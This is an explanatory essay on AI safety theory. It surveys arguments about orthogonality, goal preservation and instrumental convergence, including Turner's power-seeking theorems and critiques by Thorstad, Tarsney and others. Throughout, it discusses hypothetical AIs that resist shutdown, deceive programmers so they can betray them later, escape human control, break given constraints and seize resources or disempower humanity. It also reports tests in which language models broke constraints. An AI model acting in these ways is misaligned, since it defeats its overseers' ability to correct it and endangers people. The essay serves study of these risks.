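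A critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, but she doesn't press it. She works on the wall the first day and leaves it unfinished on the second, because she no longer wants it blue. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she is never irrational.

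The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. The paper's answer is that a goal is a special kind of means. If an agent gives up a goal, she no longer has it by the time she fails to achieve it. The critic responds that irrationality consists in neglecting the necessary means, whether or not the agent later regrets the result.

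Which side is right depends on how the agent judges the future. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t. An agent could score every future state by its present goal, V₀, and maximize the sum of V₀(s_t). Or it could score each state by the goal it will have at that time, V_t, and maximize the sum of V_t(s_t).

Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips today and can rewrite itself tonight to want cakes. Tomorrow it will make 1,000 cakes if it rewrites itself, or 10 more paperclips if it doesn't. The table shows how its options score under the two methods.

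| | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to wanting cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by its present goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Scored by its goal at the time | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 |

An agent that judges possible futures by its present goal will protect that goal. A paperclip maximizer is this kind of agent, because it ranks whole futures by how many paperclips they contain. An agent that instead judges each future by the goal it would have then will want to switch to whatever goal is easiest to achieve.

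Southan says that the argument does not depend on any particular way of scoring outcomes and is not a prediction of what an agent will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. So even if the paper's argument is correct, it gives little reason to expect a paperclip maximizer to give up paperclips. It also gives no reason to expect that an AI that abandoned its goal would choose a better one.

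### An AI that would rewrite its own goal

Häggström describes a case in which protecting a goal would be a mistake by the agent's own standards. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer expects there to be more paperclips if it gives up its goal, so it rewrites the goal. Häggström notes that the threat may not work on an agent whose decision theory makes it resistant to blackmail.

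Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) tell a gentler version in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. A paperclip maximizer reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to care about them, but they would not believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. It later adds the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier for people to check. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

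An AI would normally change its goal only if it expected the change to produce a better result by the standard of its old goal, it cared how others would treat it, and others could see at least part of what its goals were. People most fear an AI that quickly becomes far more powerful than anyone else. Such an AI would not care how others treated it, so Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its goal.

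The third condition is also hard to meet. In the story, the machine's best option at the start would have been to keep its goal, fool people into trusting it and betray them later. It rewrites its goal only because fooling them would not work. Even after the change, it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to restore the old goal.

These machines all change their goals because of threats and incentives, not because they discover that paperclips are worthless. They would have adopted a worse goal just as readily if that had produced more paperclips.

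### Could learning a goal make an AI ethical?

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the American philosopher Steve Petersen suggests a way for a superintelligence to reach a better goal that does not rely on threats. He points out that "maximize paperclips" is a very vague instruction. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy that they would snap if anyone used them. If an object counts only when someone might clip paper with it, the machine will have to leave some paper and people in the world. Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

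An agent can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it helps with a further goal. It is harder to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it checks that goal against something further, the further thing is its real final goal, and if it checks it against nothing, any change is arbitrary. Petersen thinks the agent can look for coherence instead, adjusting its beliefs and aims until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond revision. Ebenezer Scrooge may do something like this when he comes to value good cheer over money.

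An agent whose plans are coherent over time has to cooperate with its future selves. For software, Petersen argues, the boundary between a future self and someone else is blurred, because a program can copy itself, split and swap memories. An AI is connected to its successors by the goal they share. He extends this connection back to the AI's designers, who had aims of their own and passed a goal on to it. To learn what that goal was, the AI would consider what they meant, and so would try to make useful paperclips. Its designers' aims are in turn connected with those of other people. He suggests that making all of these aims fit together plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

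The step backwards, which Petersen describes as his own addition, is the hardest to accept. An AI has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will then produce more of what it wants, but it has no similar reason to conform to its predecessors. A woman may know exactly why her parents sent her to law school and still leave to play the trombone. An AI would treat its designers' intentions as the standard for its own goal only if someone had managed to build it that way.

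Petersen also allows an exception for simple goals that programmers might be able to specify completely, for example by describing a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to a fixed tolerance. A superintelligence with such a goal would have nothing to learn about it, and humans "would still be in serious trouble". He thinks there is about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, which he admits is low enough to call for great caution.

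### Evidence from trained machines

Dung looks at reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI system tries various actions and receives a numerical reward for some of them. Training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Developers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become very good at collecting it. Some systems learn to exploit video games by doing something pointless, such as moving in circles indefinitely, because it earns points. Their skill has not led them to a more sensible aim.

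Peter Railton, an American philosopher, has argued that intelligence and moral sensitivity may develop together, citing evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, most superintelligences might turn out decent even though an indecent one is possible. Dung replies that this would show only that a superintelligence was good at moral reasoning. It might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have the goal of making paperclips. He argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an agent cannot acquire certain abilities unless it has certain final goals.

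Dung's reply is a stronger defense of the thesis than of the prediction that people will build dangerous machines. The video-game examples show that narrow skills can go with almost any reward. As he acknowledges, they don't show that developers could use just any reward to train an AI that is good at a wide range of real-world tasks. He also treats the reward as the system's final goal, but, as Yudkowsky warned, training can produce a goal other than the intended one. That goal might be better or worse.

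Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an AI's goal might change as the AI reflects, and eventually settle. According to the orthogonality thesis, the AI could settle on almost any goal. If the hopeful argument is right, it would always settle on what is morally best. An intermediate possibility is that it could settle on any of a moderate number of goals, some good for humans and some not, in which case its initial goal would matter a great deal.

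### Moral truth might not favour humans

An AI that reliably did what was morally best would be safe for humans only if human survival was part of what was best. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they do not advocate extinction and add that it need not involve harming anyone. Häggström gives a more alarming example from Bostrom. If only pleasure has value, a perfectly moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be the best use of that matter, so the superintelligence would kill everyone without making any moral mistake.

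## Why would an AI with unrelated goals want power and resources?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Most conceivable goals have nothing to do with people. An AI that only wanted to prove theorems or count grains of sand would not be hostile to people. If it came into conflict with them, the cause would probably be something it needed to achieve its goal.

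### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still be dangerous. His opening example, quoted at length in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), is a robot that plays chess. Omohundro claimed that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because more time and computing power would help it win at chess.

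Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and said they will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word misleading, because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. Most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, since not filing causes trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to file.

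Bostrom claims that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, achieving certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals.

Instrumental reasons give people a way to predict what an AI will do without knowing its final goal. If they knew more about the AI, they could use other evidence, such as what its designers meant it to want or, if it were a copy of a human brain, what that person wanted. Bostrom expected predictions from instrumental reasons to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them achieve their goals.

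### Survival, stable goals, self-improvement and resources

An agent with goals for the future can usually do more to achieve them if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. That reason is weaker when something else would pursue the same goals equally well. For example, a paperclip maximizer would lose little by being switched off if a perfectly reliable successor took over.

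An AI might also protect itself by making copies. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of Omohundro's argument, predicts that AIs will want to spread copies over a wide area, so that losing one is less of a disaster. Each copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

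Bostrom regards keeping the same final goal as in a sense more fundamental than survival, at least for software. A program can move to another machine or run as many copies, so it may not matter to the program whether any one copy survives, as long as something keeps pursuing the goal. But he allows that an AI might change its goal to win trust, like the paperclip maximizer that came to care about its programmers, or because it had always wanted to become more compassionate. It might also delete a part of its goal that took up a lot of memory and would almost never affect its actions.

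A related drive is to keep an accurate measure of success. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), almost all self-improving systems will protect the part of themselves that measures it. If a paperclip maximizer's counter got stuck at a trillion, the machine might stop after making hardly any paperclips, so it has a reason to keep the counter accurate.

Self-improvement helps an AI pursue its goal because a more intelligent agent finds better plans, but it can conflict with keeping that goal. Bales and colleagues report Salib's objection that an AI may be unable to control what its improved successor wants. The AI would then face the same problem its developers faced with it, and might decide that improving itself is too risky.

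An agent that maximizes its expected success never expects to do worse by gathering free information, because it can always ignore what it learns. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney connects information gathering to a theorem on this point, which Good published in 1966.

Resources are useful for almost anything that takes work. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI that wants to prove mathematical theorems. It could spend money on research assistants, or on computers that search through possible proofs. Resources create the most obvious conflict with humans of anything on the list. An AI that wanted to survive might be no threat to people who were content to leave it running, but people could no longer use any land, metal or energy that it used.

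### A mathematical version

Some researchers suspected that this reasoning attributes human ambitions to machines. To clarify the dispute, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about agents in simplified environments in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Each environment has a set of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a numerical reward to each state. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

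They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power an agent has in state s is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. They multiply the remaining total by (1 − γ)/γ to get a reward per step, then average over many reward functions. A state therefore gives an agent more power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

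In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Once it enters a room, it can't leave. In the right-hand room, it can move between two states and stay in whichever it prefers. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can't stay in one of them, so it can be there at most every other step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After shutting down, the agent receives the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, it can choose the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average. The average for the left-hand room is between these, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. By this measure, shutting down gives the agent the least power and going right gives it the most.

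A simpler calculation, not theirs, shows how more options can appeal to agents with very different goals. Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to a single end state, or keep running and choose one of three others: a warehouse full of paperclips, staples or thumbtacks. The four end states get independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, so the chance of a tie is zero.

By symmetry, each of the four end states has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. Shutting down is best only if the off state has the highest reward, so the probability that it is better to keep running is 3/4. If running led to a choice among 99 end states, the probability would be 99/100. Even a machine that neither enjoys running nor fears being off would keep running, because the end state with the highest reward is probably one it can reach only by running.

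Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to four end states. In 6 of them, being off gets the highest reward, and in the other 18, one of the warehouses does.

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by a similar count. They start with any set of rewards, reassign them among the states in different ways, and compare how many reassignments favour each action. More reassignments favour keeping more options open if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning a part that would match the smaller set if someone relabelled the states. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this structure.

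The tendency also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If γ were 0, only the next step would matter. With rewards drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent would then be as likely to go left as right, because the extra options on the right all come later.

### What the result assumes about how goals are drawn

The figure of 3/4 assumes that, before anyone knows the machine's goal, each end state is equally likely to be its favourite. Developers do not choose goals that way. If their training made it 90% likely that the machine liked being off best, there would be only a 10% chance that it should keep running, however many kinds of stationery it could choose from. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their own example, noting that an agent rewarded only for entering the left-hand room will certainly go left.

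The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn little about what an agent will do by reassigning its rewards. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more of the possible reassignments would favour a crime, but he would be hardly more likely to commit one.

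An AI trained to be helpful might similarly be unlikely to acquire most of the goals in the count. The comparison works only if the training is about as effective as a decent upbringing, which is disputed. Clark says that Krakovna and Kramar have tried to narrow the range of goals by counting only those consistent with an agent's training. They argue that an agent that learns one of these goals is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument assumes that the agent has learned one of these goals but does not determine which.

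The result also depends on what counts as a separate state. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which agents can never leave. In each state they do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the warehouse example, if nine varieties of sleep replaced "off", there would be a 9/12 chance that the machine's favourite end state was a form of sleep, reversing the original odds.

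An obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between varieties of sleep, and so would give them all similar rewards. Thorstad finds this plausible, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states. If nine nearly identical states should count as roughly one, we have to know what the agent cares about before we start counting.

### Biases instead of guarantees

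Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are unknown, and asks what she would probably do if her desires were selected at random. He finds her biased towards keeping her desires, towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards choices that give her more options later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources. He also denies that we should think she is more likely than not to promote her own survival.

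These biases can favour humans, including the bias towards having more choices later. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close off options for Sia, for example by leaving her with fewer agents to interact with, even though it could also stop people from interfering with her plans.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set Gallow's objection aside because most of his analysis deals with single decisions. They expect a dangerous AI to make a sequence of decisions, in which it could gain power first and use it later. It isn't clear how much this helps, because an agent that committed to a complete plan at the start would be making one large decision, and an agent that chose afresh at each step would be making many single ones. Either way, its random desires would have to favour gaining power when it chose.

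Tarsney's analysis covers sequences of decisions. He assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility: it scores each final outcome and chooses the plan with the highest probability-weighted average score. The scores are drawn at random. He assumes only that the method of drawing them favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of possible scores, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. The scores don't have to be independent, and some values can be more likely than others.

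On one of his definitions, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can do everything it could do in the other, plus something else. An agent with randomly drawn goals is then more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power, because having more options can never make its best option worse, and for some goals will make it better.

This gives some support to the idea that AIs would try to survive, and unlike the warehouse example, it doesn't rely on counting states. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything. A surviving agent can do nothing, which usually has much the same result as being destroyed, but it also has other options. Dreamland looks less attractive on this definition, because an agent could presumably count sheep without going there.

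Tarsney proves a stronger result for an agent that can gain a little more control over everything at once. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it will prefer to have the extra control, whatever its goals, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power may give an agent something close to this broad control, though Tarsney warns that treating them as useful for every goal is an idealization.

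However, real choices usually involve giving up one kind of control to gain another. Tarsney proves that it is then sometimes impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about what it wants. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can either exclude one, leaving the other two equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Suppose also that one agent is easy to please and scores two of the outcomes 1 and the third 0, while another is hard to please and scores only one outcome 1 and the rest 0.

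| | Expected score from excluding one outcome | Expected score from favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easy-to-please agent should rule out the outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent should favour the outcome it likes. Neither option gives both agents more power, so knowing that agents tend to prefer power doesn't tell us what an unknown agent would do.

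It is easier to predict that an agent will seek power if it has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such an agent has little need to trade one kind of control for another. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents of the kind he studies, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. If instead many powerful agents kept one another in check, pursuing power would usually be very risky, and an agent might sacrifice things it wanted for little gain.

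The question of whether an AI must destroy humanity usually assumes an AI powerful enough to do so, and Tarsney's results are most informative about such an AI. But the results still depend on ignorance about the AI's goals. An AI might intrinsically dislike seeking power, and Tarsney thinks that someone who knew nothing about its goals should consider this no more likely than that it intrinsically likes seeking power. Developers who had trained an AI to avoid power would have some evidence that it disliked seeking power, though they might not be certain the training had worked.

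### From "power would help" to "the agent will pursue it"

Thorstad separates the two parts of Bostrom's thesis, since an agent might not pursue power even if power would improve its chance of achieving its goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

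An agent that pursues power may want only a modest amount. Most people try to earn a living, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the usual case for catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

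The bank example is a good reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone, but a weaker reply to fears about a paperclip maximizer. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he has other values that count against it. An AI that gives no weight to people, fairness or the law would have reason to hold back only if seizing power could set back its own goal, for example because the attempt might fail and people might then destroy it.

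Thorstad argues that an AI can have goals humans dislike without being that indifferent. An AI that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would have an unintended goal, but it might still be horrified by the idea of disempowering them. Anyone predicting catastrophe would have to show that the AI gave human power far too little weight, or that it could gain so much of something else that its concern for humans would no longer affect its choice.

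Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues' theorem mainly supports the claim that agents will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Power in their sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an AI that wanted to save the whales might seek power and use it only to protect whales.

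Sharadin (2024) raises a different objection, that the usual arguments fail on either of two accounts of what it means to promote a goal. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's summary, the better-supported account compares one course of action with another. On that account, predicting a takeover requires showing that an extreme amount of power would serve the AI's goal better than a moderate amount, not just that power is useful. An AI might do better to work directly on its goal, as a specialist does, and trying to disempower humanity would have drawbacks as well as benefits.

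Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a sufficiently superior AI could gain a great deal from disempowering humanity and would need little effort to do it. They expect extreme power to be most useful for goals that have no limit in time or space, such as maximizing pleasure, and less useful for goals such as having fun tonight. They also think an AI would not have to choose between seeking power and working on its goal. People need water more urgently than exercise, but many people get both. Similarly, an AI that could do many things at once could work directly on its goal while gaining power.

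The reply is plausible if taking power really does require few resources. If it requires many, an AI would have to use resources that could have gone into making paperclips, and it might make more paperclips by leaving people alone.

An advanced AI might not maximize anything. Training might instead give it competing habits that depend on the situation, as some human behaviour does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AI able to do every kind of intellectual work would almost certainly be able to plan, and that by planning it would see how useful power could be. Even habits could lead it to seek power if training had reinforced the ones that worked. But an AI that sees the use of power may still have other habits or values that stop it from seeking power, as in Thorstad's example of the bank.

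### Human control as a cost to almost any goal

Clark defends instrumental convergence without assuming that goals are random. He starts with an agent whose goal takes time to achieve and does not itself require humans to live and do well. As long as people can switch the agent off or change its goal, they might do so before it succeeds.

Suppose a machine will make 1,000 paperclips if nobody interferes, and none if people stop it at the start. If there is a 10% chance that they will stop it, the expected number of paperclips is 900. If the machine reduced that chance to 5%, the expected number would rise to 950. The calculation would be much the same if its goal were to prove theorems, so the argument doesn't depend on which goal the machine has or how it came to have it.

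This answers only part of Gallow's objection. Clark's argument concerns the goal an agent already has, so it doesn't depend on how likely other goals are. He adds that Gallow himself finds biases towards keeping desires and towards having more choices later. Clark also says his argument needs no bias towards survival. If a goal requires the agent to keep working, shutting the agent down too early makes success less likely.

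But Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the machine will do. If gaining those 50 extra paperclips would use up enough steel to make 60, the machine should accept the risk. Even when reducing the risk is worthwhile, the machine could do so without attacking anyone, by making itself indispensable or by influencing people so that they don't want to stop it.

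Clark's argument also requires the agent to believe that human intervention would never correct its mistakes. A machine that sometimes miscounted paperclips, and expected its overseers to notice, could make more paperclips with supervision than without it. Its incentive to escape control would then be weaker, and might disappear.

### Three routes from power to catastrophe

Tarsney distinguishes three ways an AI's pursuit of power could lead to catastrophe, none of which makes extinction inevitable. The loss of human power might itself be the catastrophe, even if everyone lived on in comfort.

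An AI can gain power without taking any away from people. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each of them has complete power to choose the toppings. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. An AI with goals incompatible with human goals would then have some reason to disempower people.

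The methods an AI uses to gain or keep power could also be catastrophic. Tarsney gives the examples of wiping people out or enslaving them so that they can never threaten the AI's position. Enslaving people would not cause extinction. An AI would have more reason to kill everyone if humans were hard to control but easy to kill. If they posed no threat, it would have no reason to kill them for its own safety.

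An AI might use power it has gained to pursue a final goal that is disastrous for humanity, such as turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. The danger then depends on how much the goal requires. An AI whose goal was to prove one particular theorem might seize every computer on Earth, but it would no longer need them if it found the proof a few hours later.

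## Which goals end in converting everything, and which stop short?

An AI whose only goal is to prove one particular theorem can achieve that goal completely. If its goal were instead to prove as many theorems as possible, it would still care only about mathematics, but it could never finish and could always use another computer.

This is a difference in the shape of the two goals. Shape also includes where and when a goal applies, how much the agent values the distant future, and whether some methods are off limits. The table shows several shapes of one goal, making paperclips, for an AI that could seize the Earth without any risk.

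| Shape | The AI wants | Would seizing the Earth help? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | As many paperclips as possible | Yes |
| Bounded | At least a million paperclips | A little, by making success more certain |
| Local | As many paperclips as possible in one warehouse | Mainly by protecting the warehouse |
| Limited in time | As many paperclips as possible by midnight | Only if it could do so before midnight |
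| Impatient | As many as possible, and the sooner the better | Only if the gain outweighed the delay |
| Constrained | As many as possible without killing anyone | Only if it could do so by permitted means |

### A million paperclips and a one-in-a-million doubt

Asking an AI for a fixed number of paperclips might not make its goal safe. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 and might never stop recounting them. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to his book, lists such cases under "infrastructure profusion", his term for an AI turning most resources into equipment for its goal at humanity's expense.

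Suppose an AI scores 1 if there are at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has made what it believes to be a million, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it miscounted. Its expected score is therefore 1 − 10⁻⁶, or 0.999999. Suppose also that each unit of resources it spends on recounting, and on replacing any missing paperclips, halves the remaining chance of failure. After n units, its expected score is

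1 − 10⁻⁶/2ⁿ

This gets closer to 1 with every unit but never reaches it. If the AI loses nothing by using resources, it always does slightly better by using more.

Now suppose that each unit reduces its score by a small amount c. Having spent n units, the AI should spend another only if

10⁻⁶/2ⁿ⁺¹ > c

The left side halves each time, so the AI eventually stops, however small c is. If c is a billionth (10⁻⁹), the AI spends the ninth unit, which raises the expected score by about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but not the tenth, which would raise it by slightly less than 10⁻⁹.

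The AI would also stop if it had some other way of checking. Recounting can never gain it more than 10⁻⁶ in total, so it will not spend more than R units, where

c × R = 10⁻⁶

With c at a billionth, R is 1,000 units. If a unit is a kilogram of matter, a cost of only about 2 × 10⁻³¹ per kilogram is enough to stop the AI from using all 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of the Earth. People would die long before the AI had used that much. Stopping it from using up the atmosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, would take a cost about a million times higher, which is still tiny.

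However, the downside has to affect something the AI cares about. An AI whose only goal is to make a million paperclips loses nothing by using up the Earth's steel. Bostrom allowed for such exceptions. In a passage quoted in a blog summary of his book, *Superintelligence* (2020), he warned that the AI might not stop at a million "unless the AI's motivation system is of a special kind" or its final goal contained something more.

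Risk could also deter an AI with a limited goal from seizing the Earth. If the AI saw a one-in-a-million chance that it hadn't made enough paperclips, and seizing the Earth carried a one-in-100,000 chance that people would fight back and destroy them, the plan would add more risk than it removed. An AI with an open-ended goal might accept a much larger risk because it has much more to gain.

Some current AI systems also check too much. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of AI agents in which one agent searches for answers and another verifies them. Sometimes the verifier keeps rejecting answers, and the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. This extra checking makes the systems worse at their task, whereas Bostrom's AI keeps checking because doing so serves its goal.

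### Limits of place, time and patience

An AI whose goal concerns only one place may still have reason to act elsewhere. If it cares only about the paperclips in one warehouse, it has no use for more steel once the warehouse is full, but it may still want to protect the paperclips from fire, theft and demolition. If it wants the warehouse to stay full forever, it must also guard against wars and rising seas, and controlling the Earth might help with both.

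A deadline removes this long-term concern. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by midnight has no reason to build factories that will open next year. It also has no reason to keep counting after midnight, because it would be too late to replace any missing paperclips. But it would not care what happened afterward, so if the fastest way to make paperclips released a poison that killed people a week later, their deaths would not count against its plan.

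An impatient AI cares less about outcomes the further in the future they are. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that a short time horizon should make long-term investments less attractive than working directly on the goal. How short the horizon has to be depends on what the AI could gain by waiting.

Suppose an AI can make a million paperclips a year indefinitely. Or it can spend ten years taking over the Earth, making none, and then make a trillion (10¹²) a year. Each year of delay multiplies the value of a paperclip by γ. Taking over is better if

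γ¹⁰ × 10¹² > 10⁶

which is true whenever γ is above about 0.25. Even an AI that valued next year's paperclips at only 30% of this year's would choose to take over. Impatience is much better protection for distant stars. If γ is 0.9, a paperclip made in a thousand years is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of one made today. Such an AI might convert the Earth and leave most of the galaxy alone.

An AI might also value each additional paperclip less than the one before, which would make it averse to risk. Suppose its score for n paperclips is n/(n + 1,000,000), and it already has a million, for a score of 0.5. A takeover with a 40% chance of producing a trillion paperclips and a 60% chance of leaving it with none has an expected score of about 0.4, so the AI should decline, although an AI that valued every paperclip equally should accept. But the cautious AI would also accept if its chance of success rose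 above about 50%, so its caution protects people only while they have a good chance of stopping it.

### Forbidding certain means

A constraint rules out an action no matter what the action would achieve, while a penalty only lowers the action's score. Suppose an AI gains one point for each paperclip it makes and loses a billion points for each person it kills. It would lose 8 × 10¹⁸ points by killing all eight billion people. If it could turn the whole Earth into one-gram paperclips, it would gain 6 × 10²⁷ points, so it would accept the penalty.

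A system built on optimization can have absolute limits. A chess program never moves a rook diagonally, however much it would gain, because it compares only legal moves. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it argues that such systems inevitably treat values that should be absolute limits as weights to trade against others.

Removing killing from the list of options is harder. An AI has to predict which actions will kill someone, and almost any large construction project might. An AI that must avoid every such risk can do hardly anything, and allowing small risks requires someone to decide how small. A rule against killing may also fail to cover some actions that lead to death, such as gradually buying up all the farmland.

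A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argues that an AI that can understand "make ten paperclips" can understand the rest too. This is reasonable, but an AI that understands a limit might not keep to it.

Current AI systems often break the constraints they are given when they are under pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports tests of eight language models on economic tasks with constraints. Every model broke some constraints, at rates ranging from 8.5% of cases for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. Because the tests put the models under pressure, the rates don't measure how often models break constraints in ordinary use. But the results do show that adding a constraint to a task is different from giving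 an AI a constrained goal.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

A goal might include much of what people value and still omit something important. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The human always wants more of every feature, and the robot always wants more of those in its goal. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources, and each feature has a lowest possible level.

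The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's work brings the world to a final state, every feature missing from its goal will be at its lowest level. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal. The robot would prefer that result, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement. The squares of the levels of these four things cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose each level starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below 0. The system does best by raising revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and letting diversity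 and well-being fall to 0, which reduces the total to about 14.1.

The designers are worse off, but not catastrophically, because they lose only 10 points when all diversity and well-being are gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in a second theorem that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. Pushing the world too far in any direction must be either physically impossible or bad for the human, and something the goal leaves out must be able to fall low enough. If an AI's goal leaves out human survival, the lowest level survival can fall to is extinction.

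The first theorem relies on strong assumptions. The robot must always want more of the features in its goal, so the result doesn't apply to an AI that is satisfied with a million paperclips. Its goal must never change, and it must pursue that goal as far as physics allows, with nobody able to stop it. Everything people value must also compete with its goal for resources. In the model, keeping people healthy only uses up resources, whereas a real factory may need healthy workers. That need would protect people only until machines could do the work with fewer resources.

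Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to require the robot to leave everything outside its goal unchanged, so that any progress it made would benefit the human. But this is hard to specify, because nobody knows everything the robot would have to protect. The second is for the human to keep revising the goal, each time choosing the features where additional resources would do the most good. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them revise its goal. An AI with an open-ended goal would have an instrumental reason to prevent such revisions.

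In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed goals that depend only on outcomes, unlike goals such as imitating humans, which depend on the actions themselves. They point out that an untrained robot moving at random will probably fall over and lie there harmlessly. A superintelligent robot trying to maximize some arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce images that score highly, and people would be unlikely to survive the changes.

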